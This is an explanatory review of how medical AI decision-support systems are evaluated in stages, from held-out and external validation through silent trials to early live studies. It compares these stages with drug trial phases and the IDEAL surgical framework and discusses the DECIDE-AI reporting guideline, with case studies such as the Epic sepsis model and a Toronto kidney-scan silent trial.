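# Staged clinical evaluation of medical AI: DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and what they show about testing general AI systems

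## Background: from drug trial phases to stages for medical AI

Staged clinical evaluation tests a medical AI system in a series of studies, each closer to the care of real patients. Most of these systems are decision-support systems, which give a person information or recommendations about a particular case but leave the decision to that person. One example is a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist. Researchers usually try such a program first on stored data or simulated cases (in silico evaluation). They then run it on real incoming cases but hide its output from the people making the decisions (silent evaluation, or shadow mode). Live evaluation, in which the supported decisions affect real patients, begins with small studies and may lead to a randomized trial, which assigns patients, clinicians or sites by chance to receive the system or go without it. After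 adopting a system, hospitals monitor its performance.

Researchers have also agreed on reporting guidelines for these studies, which list what a study report must state. DECIDE-AI covers small, early live studies, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results. The stages come mostly from drug testing, though an important part comes from surgery. It is harder to say whether a similar sequence could work for general AI systems, meaning models or agents built for many tasks, because they have no single stated use, change often and can act on their own.

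### Accuracy on stored data and benefit to patients

Medical AI needs staged testing because good results on stored data have been a poor guide to what happens in a clinic. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) introduced DECIDE-AI in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They noted that some algorithms matched human experts on stored data, but there was little high-quality evidence that such algorithms improved clinicians' performance or patients' health. Researchers call this gap the "AI chasm". Proposed explanations include a lack of the money and expertise needed to bring tools into practice. Vasey and colleagues also point to a neglect of small early studies and of human factors, meaning how people and a system affect each other's performance, including usability, workload and attention.

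People writing a guideline for small early studies could be expected to give that explanation, but some cases support it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. The system had matched the accuracy of specialists in a large study on stored data. In Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, and the nurses' work suffered. The review calls the failure environmental and not algorithmic. That wording is debatable, since a screening tool that cannot handle the pictures its users are able to take has some kind of defect. Either way, a test on stored images would have exposed the problem only if the images had come from similar clinics over similarly slow connections.

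Few medical AI products have been tested in a way that could show whether they help patients. One recent analysis is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Patient outcomes measure what happened to the patient, such as death, complications or recovery. Many other devices may have evidence on process outcomes, which measure what clinicians did or found, such as a detection rate. A device without a patient outcome trial may still help patients, but nobody knows whether it does.

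### The four phases of drug testing

A company that wants to test a new drug in people in the United States first files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that includes its animal data, manufacturing details and study plans. According to *Step 3*, part of the FDA's public guide to clinical research, reviewers have 30 days to respond. They can halt a study if, for example, it would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk.

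Phase 1 is the first use of the drug in humans. Investigators give it to about 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients, increase the dose, and record what the body does with the drug and which side effects appear. *Phases of an investigation*, the passage in the US Code of Federal Regulations that defines the phases, states that phase 1 should yield enough knowledge of the drug's behaviour in the body to permit a scientifically valid phase 2 study.

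Phase 2 trials enroll people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Investigators look for early signs that the drug works against a particular condition and for its common short-term side effects. They also work out the dose for later studies, which *General Considerations for Clinical Trials* lists among the aims of exploratory research. That document, since revised, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules. FDA cautions that phase 2 studies are too small to show whether the drug will be beneficial, but investigators can use them to decide whether a large trial is worth running and how to run it.

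Phase 3 is the large comparison, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It has to establish whether the drug benefits a specific population and whether that benefit outweighs the harm. It also supplies most of the safety data, because smaller studies often miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, the chance that nobody in a group of 80 has it is 0.999 to the power of 80, or about 92%, so a phase 1 study will very likely miss it. In a group of 3,000, that chance falls to about 5%, but for a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, it is still about 74%. Surveillance and further study therefore continue after approval in phase 4, when several thousand people or more take the drug.

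Most candidate drugs drop out during the trial phases. By FDA's approximate figures, 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. Together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. If developers had gone straight to large trials, many thousands of patients would have taken drugs that trials in a few dozen or a few hundred people were enough to rule out.

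The phases follow a less strict order than their numbering suggests. US regulation allows them to overlap. ICH describes the "cardinal logic" of the series as letting earlier results shape later plans, and adds that a confirmatory trial may send developers back to basic pharmacology. The amount of evidence required is also changing, which matters to anyone who takes drug testing as a template for AI. FDA's guide still tells developers to have data from two large controlled trials before they apply to market a drug, but Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported in February that the agency would now by default require only one in most cases. Former senior officials objected to the way the agency had developed and announced the policy.

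### Why a decision-support system is not a pill

A drug acts directly on the patient's body, but a decision-support system affects the patient only through someone else's decision, so a correct warning may not change the patient's care. In an invented example, 100 hospital patients are about to deteriorate, and a warning system correctly flags 90 of them. A test on stored data would measure only that result. Staff notice the warning for 60 patients, and doctors change the treatment of 30 of them. If staff would have caught 20 of those 30 without the software, the system has changed the care of ten people, and whether they are better off depends on the treatment.

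Medical researchers call an intervention of this sort complex because its effect depends on the people who deliver it and the place where they work. This is also true of drugs, since patients skip doses and doctors prescribe badly, but to a much smaller degree. Two clinicians with different experience may get different results from the same system. One clinician may also get different results in the first week and the tenth, and researchers call this change in performance with experience a learning curve.

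Input data are another source of problems. The software receives only measurements, images and notes about the patient, and these vary with equipment and record-keeping habits. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Vasey and colleagues warn that even small shifts can substantially change clinical performance and expose patients to unexpected harm.

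The makers of medical AI can also change its software at any time. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026), an analysis of registered trials, contrasts drugs, whose molecular composition is fixed, with AI systems, which vendors and hospitals may recalibrate, retrain and update. It suggests that AI trials often evaluate systems that are still changing. The contrast may be a little too strong, since a developer can freeze a system for the length of a trial, but the result may still not hold for the version that hospitals use a year later. Studies therefore need to name the system version, a unique reference for the state of the model, software and hardware at one point in time.

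### What surgery contributed

Surgeons had already faced a similar problem. A new operation changes as its inventors practise it, and its results depend on who performs it. A randomized trial that starts too early compares an established procedure with one that is still being developed, performed by surgeons who are still learning it, but if the trial starts too late, everyone may already have adopted the new operation.

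The IDEAL framework for surgical innovation (idea, development, exploration, assessment, long-term study) deals with this by allowing the procedure to change before the large trial. Stage 0 is preclinical work, and stage 1 is the first use in patients. In stages 2a (development) and 2b (exploration), surgeons refine the procedure, analyse operators' learning curves and study how differences among patients and operators affect the results. Large-scale efficacy testing begins in stage 3, and stage 4 is long-term follow-up.

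Vasey and colleagues drew on IDEAL because AI systems share both features: developers modify them repeatedly, and their effect varies with the user. Some methodologists hold that a system must not change at all during a comparative trial, because the result would then have no clear meaning. Under IDEAL, developers can adjust the system earlier, during small live studies, provided that they do so safely and report each change. They then take an optimized, fixed version into the large trial. Vasey and colleagues still used the drug model for safety, and compared early live studies with phases 1 and 2.

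The surgical analogy has a limit. A modified operation spreads as individual surgeons learn it, but a software update can overnight reach every hospital that uses the system, long after the exploratory stages are over.

### Five schemes side by side

Several authors have since drawn up stages for AI. You and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) proposed four phases, modelled on drug trials, for hospitals that deploy AI: safety, efficacy, effectiveness against the existing standard, and monitoring. Rokach sorted registered trials into five ordered stages. The table compares both schemes with the drug phases, IDEAL, and the pathway that Vasey and colleagues drew for AI in health care.

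| Purpose | Drugs | Surgery (IDEAL) | AI pathway (Vasey and colleagues) | Hospital phases (You and colleagues) | Trial ladder (Rokach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use in people | Preclinical tests | Stage 0 | In silico evaluation | No separate phase | Retrospective validation |
| Testing on real cases with the output hidden | None | None | Silent evaluation | No separate phase | Silent prospective evaluation |
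| Safety and early signs of benefit, small scale | Phases 1 and 2 | Stages 1, 2a and 2b | Early live clinical evaluation | Phase 1, safety; phase 2, efficacy | Interventional decision-support trial |
| Comparison, large scale | Phase 3 | Stage 3 | Comparative prospective evaluation | Phase 3, effectiveness against the existing standard | Interventional decision-support trial |
| Follow-up after adoption | Phase 4 | Stage 4 | Vigilance | Phase 4, monitoring | No surveillance stage; workflow-integrated deployment comes nearest |
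| Operation without human review of each decision | None | None | None | None | Semi-autonomous clinical operation |

The stages of medical AI evaluation match drug trial phases less closely than a table suggests. In silent evaluation, researchers run the system on current patients without anyone acting on its output, so they can observe its failures without affecting care. Drug testing has no equivalent, because a patient who takes a drug is exposed to its effects. You et al. name their phases after the question each is meant to settle, not the patient's exposure, so their "safety" phase doesn't specify whether clinicians can see the output. A hospital could gather much of its safety evidence while the output is still hidden.

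A larger disagreement is over how to classify live studies. Vasey and colleagues separate small exploratory studies from large comparative ones and base their whole guideline on that distinction. Rokach's third rung includes any trial that enrols patients prospectively, gives recommendations to clinicians or patients and measures the effect. A study with a dozen doctors and a trial across 50 hospitals can therefore be on the same rung, so the number of trials there is a poor measure of how many systems have had a serious comparison.

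Near the top of that ladder, workflow-integrated deployment means that a system is already part of routine care while researchers evaluate it, for instance with a stepped-wedge design, in which sites switch to the system one after another. This is closer to a late comparative trial than to surveillance. The last rung, semi-autonomous operation, covers systems such as insulin pumps that adjust the dose themselves. But a system's autonomy doesn't show how much evidence there is for it. Such a pump can be in its first feasibility study or in its tenth year on the market. The ladder mixes autonomy with amount of evidence, and its labels proved hard to apply. Rokach counted 6 semi-autonomous trials using the ladder and 184 using a separate scale of autonomy, attributed the difference to inconsistent labels in the source data, and recommended the larger figure.

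Other reviews use different numbers of stages. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* has three, the last of which covers everything from first live use onward. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* has six, because it separates the original development work from testing on data from other places and periods. In 2022 Vasey and colleagues wrote that the field had no commonly agreed names or definitions for its stages, and more recent schemes have not supplied any. This confusion affects how researchers use evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed systems, criticizes authors for citing studies of very different design together, as though they all supported the same claims about clinical use. For example, a system described as "prospectively validated" may have produced output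 that no clinician saw.

### How experts agree on a reporting guideline

The stages for medical AI are not settled, but agreement on what a report must contain partly makes up for the lack of agreed names. If every paper states who used the system, which version they used, on which patients, and how it affected the decision, readers can work out for themselves which stage the study belongs to.

Reporting guidelines usually come from a Delphi process, a survey in which experts rate a list of candidate items separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and rate again. For DECIDE-AI, the team drew up 54 candidate items from the literature, institutional documents and expert opinion. In the first round, 123 experts completed the questionnaire. They scored items from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical", and made 64 proposals for new items. The team reworded, merged and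 split the items into a list of 53, which 138 experts rated in the second round. A consensus group of 16 people then met online in June 2021, discussed every item and voted anonymously. An item needed 80% of the votes, not counting blanks and abstentions. The resulting list had 27 items, 17 specific to AI and 10 that would suit almost any study. Another 16 experts, independent of the consensus group, commented on the wording before publication.

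With an 80% threshold and all 16 voters taking part, an item needs 13 votes in favour, so four opponents can keep it out. The resulting list is cautious. For example, the group considered users' trust in the system important but left it out because there was no accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues concede that consensus tends toward conservatism and that their panel, despite having 151 experts from 18 countries, leaned toward Europe, especially the United Kingdom.

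Expert agreement on what a paper should report is not evidence that a reporting checklist improves papers. The DECIDE-AI paper acknowledges this and leaves the guideline's effect to later study. It cites evidence that adopting CONSORT, the older guideline for randomized trials in general, improved reporting.

### Which guideline serves which study

Four of the five main guidelines extend an older guideline and belong to a study design:

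- TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, and concentrates on the model's performance.
- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, whether during development or in a clinic with the output hidden.
- SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol of a randomized trial, which investigators write before the trial begins.
- CONSORT-AI covers the report of a randomized trial once it is over.

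DECIDE-AI is instead for a stage of evaluation. It is a stand-alone guideline for any small, early live study, whatever the design. The team saw no alternative, because early studies take many forms and no existing guideline covered all of their main concerns. A paper may therefore need two checklists. For example, researchers who follow patients through a hospital's first months with a new system would use DECIDE-AI for the stage and could add STROBE, the general guideline for observational studies, for the design.

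After the first round, DECIDE-AI's experts dropped two items, both on health economics, which many of them regarded as a separate kind of evaluation. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care*, a systematic review, records that a different guideline, CHEERS-AI, covers health economics. Silent evaluation has had no guideline of its own. STARD-AI covers accuracy, but a silent study can also show whether the data arrive on time and how often the system cannot handle a patient's case. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, is developing guidance for such trials.

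### Reporting, quality and approval

A complete report can describe a bad study. Vasey and colleagues state that adherence to their guideline is no sign of methodological quality, which other tools assess. For example, they note that authors who never examined users' learning curves can satisfy the item on that subject by saying so and explaining why. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer*, a clinical review, says that the whole family of guidelines supports transparency but does not establish that a study was sound or that a system works. The guidelines can still help indirectly, because an author who has to write "we did not examine this" may decide to examine it next time, and readers at least learn what is missing.

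Regulatory approval is a separate matter. Regulators classify a system by its intended use, meaning the condition, patients, users and setting the developer says it is for. They then decide whether the developer may sell it for that use. Early studies can inform the decision, and the DECIDE-AI team matched its first list of items to the information regulators commonly require. But the team did not tie the guideline to any particular regulatory procedure, because the rules differ between countries and because scientific evaluation and regulatory assessment have somewhat different aims.

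A drug's developer normally has to complete a large controlled trial before approval. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, current rules for AI devices cover safe updating, transparency, common baselines for clinical evaluation and monitoring after release, but do not yet require prospective, pre-registered trials that demonstrate patient outcomes across diverse sites and subgroups. A developer can therefore bring an AI system to market without the equivalent of a phase 3 trial, and whether anyone runs one depends largely on hospitals, funders and researchers.

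## Testing a system before its output affects patients

Developers and hospitals can learn a lot about a system before anyone treats a patient on its advice. The test that takes the least work measures accuracy on stored cases kept out of training. Teams can then test the system on stored cases from other hospitals, run experiments in which people use it on simulated cases, and finally run it silently on current patients. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) recommended the three accuracy tests in this order. The experiments with people can happen at almost any point, but it makes sense to run them before connecting the system to a hospital's live records, because making that connection takes more work.

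The team should decide in advance which results would stop the project at each step. Morley and colleagues want developers to define the intended clinical outcomes, preferably in public, before they build anything, so that they can't switch later to an outcome that looks good. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, advise against universal cut-offs. They would have clinicians and developers set a pass mark for each application according to its risks. That seems right, since a missed infection and an unnecessary scan are not equally bad, but it also gives developers plenty of room to set a low pass mark.

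### Accuracy on held-out data

The first test shows whether the model has learned something that applies to new patients or has only fitted its training cases. Most systems produce a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to trigger an alert. At that threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag. With a lower threshold, the system flags more patients who have the condition but also more who don't.

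A clinician who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the condition. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, answers that. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of patients have the condition. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have it, and the system flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 16%. At a prevalence of 20%, the same system would have a PPV of 69%. A developer who tests it on a dataset in which half the patients are ill will measure a PPV of 90%, and a hospital that buys it because of that figure will get more false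 alerts than it expects if the condition is less common among its patients.

Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms among patients without the condition, across all thresholds. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't account for prevalence, so staff can't tell from it alone how many false alerts they will get.

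A project should stop here if no threshold keeps both missed cases and false alerts at a tolerable number at the prevalence the hospital expects, or if the system does no better than a simple score that clinicians already use. A good result proves little, however, because the held-out cases usually come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training cases. The test therefore can't show whether the model depends on a quirk that all these cases share.

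Another problem with testing language models is that their training text may include the test cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, checked for this when they gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 diagnostic cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8% of cases from before its training cut-off and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But judging from the percentages, only about 34 cases came after the cut-off, too few to rule out a modest effect of memorization.

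### Accuracy at other hospitals

External validation tests a model on data from another hospital, or from another period at the same one. It shows how far the model's accuracy depends on where the developers got their data. Differences in equipment and record-keeping can cause dataset shift, and *Personalized Medicine in Pediatric Urology* (2026) also lists differences in the patients, in how common the disease is and in how clinicians make decisions.

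Many products reach the market with little evidence of this kind. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 commercially available systems for analysing images of the eye. Seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence and eight had a single validation study. Only 38% of the 131 studies in the review were independent of the manufacturer, and only 27% reported the model version.

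The best-known case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) independently tested the model on records of 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, or 7%.

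Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Arguably more damaging, only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had about 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of one.

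Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The Michigan team has the better argument on this point, because a hospital buys a warning system to learn of sepsis before its doctors do, and a billing code is poor evidence of when the illness started.

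Later work found more problems with the first version. It used antibiotic orders as an input, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before the patients with sepsis had received treatments or medical tests. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore have come from the doctors' own suspicions. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in published external validations.

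Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as locally trained, meaning that it learns from the hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The second version outperformed the first at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

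The new version still produces many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV was 13 to 26%. The site with the highest AUC, 0.92, had a PPV of only 20%, while a site with an AUC of 0.85 reached 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. One site's analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score until that count is available.

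The study was also weaker because the alerts were already live. A doctor who responded to an alert by ordering cultures and antibiotics created the same entries that the researchers counted as suspected infection, so a false alert could be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

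A project should stop, at least at the hospital concerned, if external validation shows accuracy well below the original figure and retraining on local data doesn't restore it. It should also stop if accuracy disappears once researchers remove inputs that reflect a clinician's own suspicion. In the sepsis case, hundreds of hospitals had switched the system on before anyone published such a test.

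### Simulated use by people

An accurate system may still be of little help to the person using it. Researchers can test this safely by giving people written cases, with and without the system, and comparing the two sets of answers with each other and with those the system gives alone.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

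On their own, the chatbots identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same chatbots identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Bean and colleagues found that these participants did no better than the control group, and read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

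The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully than someone who has read about it. The three chatbots also date from 2024. A newer one might ask better follow-up questions, but researchers would need to test it with people to find out, since the 2024 models' own scores did not reveal the problem.

Doctors can have similar trouble. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 50 general physicians worked through diagnostic cases. On six of these, the median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for doctors with access to it and 74% for doctors with their usual resources. On five cases about how to manage a patient, however, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, about the same as the model's 42%, while doctors without access had a median of 34%.

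These results seem hard to reconcile with a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026. The researchers took the stored records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked a model from OpenAI's o1 series for possible diagnoses at three points: triage, the first meeting with a physician, and admission. Two experienced doctors did the same task, and two others graded all the answers without knowing which came from the model. At triage, the model gave the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% and 55.3% for the doctors, according to figures from epocrates, a medical reference service. That is 51 patients against 38 and 42. In the preprint, which had 79 cases, the gap was smaller by admission, when the model scored 79.7% and the doctors 68.4% and 75.9%.

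This result is strong because the records were real and unedited, but it has limits. Fortune (2026) reported that the two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency physicians. The researchers told KIOS in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* that the model worked from text alone. Doctors also see and hear the patient. Brodeur and colleagues note that decisions in an emergency department often depend more on who needs care first and where to send each patient than on naming the disease.

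The Boston and British findings are compatible. In Boston, trained staff had already decided what to ask, measure and write down, and the model worked from their notes. In the British experiment, a member of the public had to supply the facts and then act on the reply. The Boston study therefore gives little support for putting a chatbot in front of patients, though it would be a reasonable basis for testing a tool that reads doctors' notes and offers a second opinion.

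If people make no better decisions with the system than without it, the project shouldn't go forward in its current form. But if the system alone does far better than its users, a different interface or better user training could improve their decisions, and the developers can cheaply repeat the experiment to test these changes.

### Silent evaluation on live data

A silent run shows whether the system works on current patients, with data in the form and at the time they arrive. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) recommends it because stored data may lack the mix of cases and the variation in image quality found in clinical use.

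Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model their team built at a children's hospital in Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Most cases resolve without treatment, but some need surgery to relieve an obstruction. The model used ultrasound images to estimate how likely an infant was to need this surgery. The team trained it on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and hoped it would spare some children invasive tests and get others to surgery sooner.

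From August to December 2020, a separate research group ran the model on new patients and recorded its predictions. The doctors did not see the predictions and treated the children as usual. The AUC fell from 0.90 on held-out scans to 0.50 on the new patients. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney, healthy or not.

The team considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the image files were different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Putting the new images through the original processing steps had not removed the difference, but saving them as JPEG files and loading them again did. The team then retrained the model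 on both sets of scans and tested it in a second silent run, with 711 scans from 202 patients.

| Test data | What the team had changed | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scans | Nothing | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run | Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent run | Added age and side | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent run | Added age and side, converted images to JPEG | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
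| Second silent run | Same changes, plus retraining on scans from the first run | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The repair worked, but less completely than the AUC suggests. Specificity in the second run was 54%, below the 69% on the original held-out scans. About 11% of the scans in that run showed an obstructed kidney, so these figures imply a PPV of around 20%, meaning that about four in five flags were false. Kwong and colleagues also found a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup where they could measure it. For girls it was 100%, but only six of the girls' scans showed an obstruction.

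A doctor would soon have noticed a model that flagged every child, so this fault might have done little harm in live use. A file format that made the model miss one obstruction in four would have been much harder to spot. A team should stop if it can't explain a drop in accuracy on live data, or if the data regularly arrive too late for the prediction to be useful. After a repair, it needs new patients for the next test, as in Toronto, because a fix that works on the cases that prompted it may not work on others.

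### What silent evaluation cannot show

A silent run can't show how users would respond to the output, because nobody who makes decisions sees it. In Toronto, surgeons who saw the predictions might have learned to trust the reassuring ones and ordered fewer invasive tests, as the team hoped. Or they might have ordered more because of the many false flags. The silent results are consistent with both outcomes, and which one would occur depends on human factors that only appear in live care.

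Researchers can at least use a silent run to set an upper limit on the benefit. They can count the patients whom the system correctly flagged before staff noticed a problem, because only those patients could have been treated sooner. A live study isn't worth its risks if there are hardly any such patients. Even if there are many, the benefit could be close to zero, because staff may not act on the alerts.

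A silent run is also the last good opportunity to measure a system's accuracy before its predictions can influence the outcomes they are checked against. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons can see the model's prediction, they may operate partly because of it, and the model will then seem more accurate than it is. Live sepsis alerts can similarly prompt the care that is later counted as confirming them.

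Silent testing suits systems whose input would exist anyway, such as scans, laboratory results or doctors' notes. It suits a chatbot for patients much less well, because what a person types next depends on the last reply, so hiding the replies would end the conversation. It is even less clear whether anyone can silently test agents, which act on their own output.

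## Early live evaluation and the DECIDE-AI checklist

In a first live study, staff see a system's output and can act on it. Vasey and colleagues give such studies four aims: to show on a small scale that the system is useful in care, to check that it is safe, to study human factors, and to prepare for a larger trial. Researchers can find out whether a doctor receives the output in time, understands it, and sometimes changes a decision because of it, but they will rarely have enough patients to tell whether anyone's health improved.

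Small samples also limit what a study can show about safety. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. So if no serious injuries occur in a study of 300 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. A study of that size would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 1 in 20 patients, if the investigators checked for it.

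### What nurses in Thailand had to deal with

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand, where the eye screening system ran into poor lighting and slow internet connections. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the work as a partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health. Emma Beede was a researcher at Google Health, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. The unflattering findings are easier to believe because the company was publishing them about its own technology.

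Clinics with limited resources could not always meet the system's minimum standard for image quality. A strict standard helps prevent unreliable results from blurred photographs, but some patients then leave without a result. If the system rejects the photographs of 20 patients out of 100, a nurse has to retake them or send those patients elsewhere, and an accuracy figure calculated from the other 80 doesn't include that work. The best standard depends partly on how far a rejected patient would have to travel to see a specialist, which developers can't learn from the images.

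In the existing process, a nurse assessed each photograph before an ophthalmologist reviewed it. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses also varied in their ability to do this, although most felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present. The same AI output could therefore be much more useful to one nurse than to another.

A later prospective study in Thailand, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, compared a system's results with those of retina specialists. The system's positive results were correct 79.2% of the time and its negative results 95.5%, compared with 75.6% and 92.4% for the specialists. This is good evidence that the system could perform about as well as specialists during actual screening. But a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), still listed slow internet connections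 and problems with cameras and their operators as having no validated solutions.

### The panel behind the checklist

*The BMJ* and *Nature Medicine* published DECIDE-AI simultaneously in 2022, two years after the paper on the Thai clinics. The name stands for Developmental and Exploratory Clinical Investigations of Decision Support Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence. The 151 experts who answered its surveys came from 20 stakeholder groups, including clinicians, engineers, ethicists, regulators, patient representatives and organizations that pay for care.

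The project's steering group had recommended 83 of the 123 people who completed the first survey, so the panel may have shared its organizers' views. To counter this, the team asked four open questions as well as having people rate its first list, and received almost 44,000 words in reply. Vasey and colleagues warn that this list may have had gaps because they had found few published early live studies to draw on.

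The checklist's 17 AI-specific items have 28 subitems between them. The 10 generic items cover matters such as objectives, ethics approval, statistical methods and conflicts of interest. Several AI-specific subjects appear twice, because authors have to report both how they planned to study them and what they found.

### What authors have to report

A DECIDE-AI report starts with the system's intended use. Authors describe the condition, the patients, current practice, the people who will use the system and its intended effect on care. In the discussion, they say whether the results support that use. Readers can then see a mismatch, such as a system intended for nurses but tested only with specialists.

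Authors report how they recruited patients and users, the characteristics of both groups, how they decided on the number of each, and what training users received. Exclusion criteria must cover data as well as people, since a study may leave out a patient whose scan is unreadable. Details about users matter because early studies can attract volunteers who like new technology and may use the system more than their colleagues would.

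Researchers next report the system version, the type of algorithm, the patients whose data trained it and its results in earlier tests. They describe how staff obtained and entered the input data, how the software processed them, and what happened when data were missing or poor. This description should cover details like the change of image format that ruined a kidney model's predictions in Toronto. Researchers also describe how the system showed its output to users, ideally with a picture of the screen.

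The items on implementation cover the setting, the point in the patient's care at which staff used the system, and who made the final decision. Authors also report how often people used it, whether they used it as planned and whether it changed their work. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of decision-support systems, describes a Canadian emergency department where patients entered their symptoms on a tablet and the software prepared a summary with warning signs for the doctor. The software could not exchange data properly with the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print the summary and hand it over, which they did not always do. If a study did not report this, a reader might blame the summaries for a lack of benefit when some doctors had never received them.

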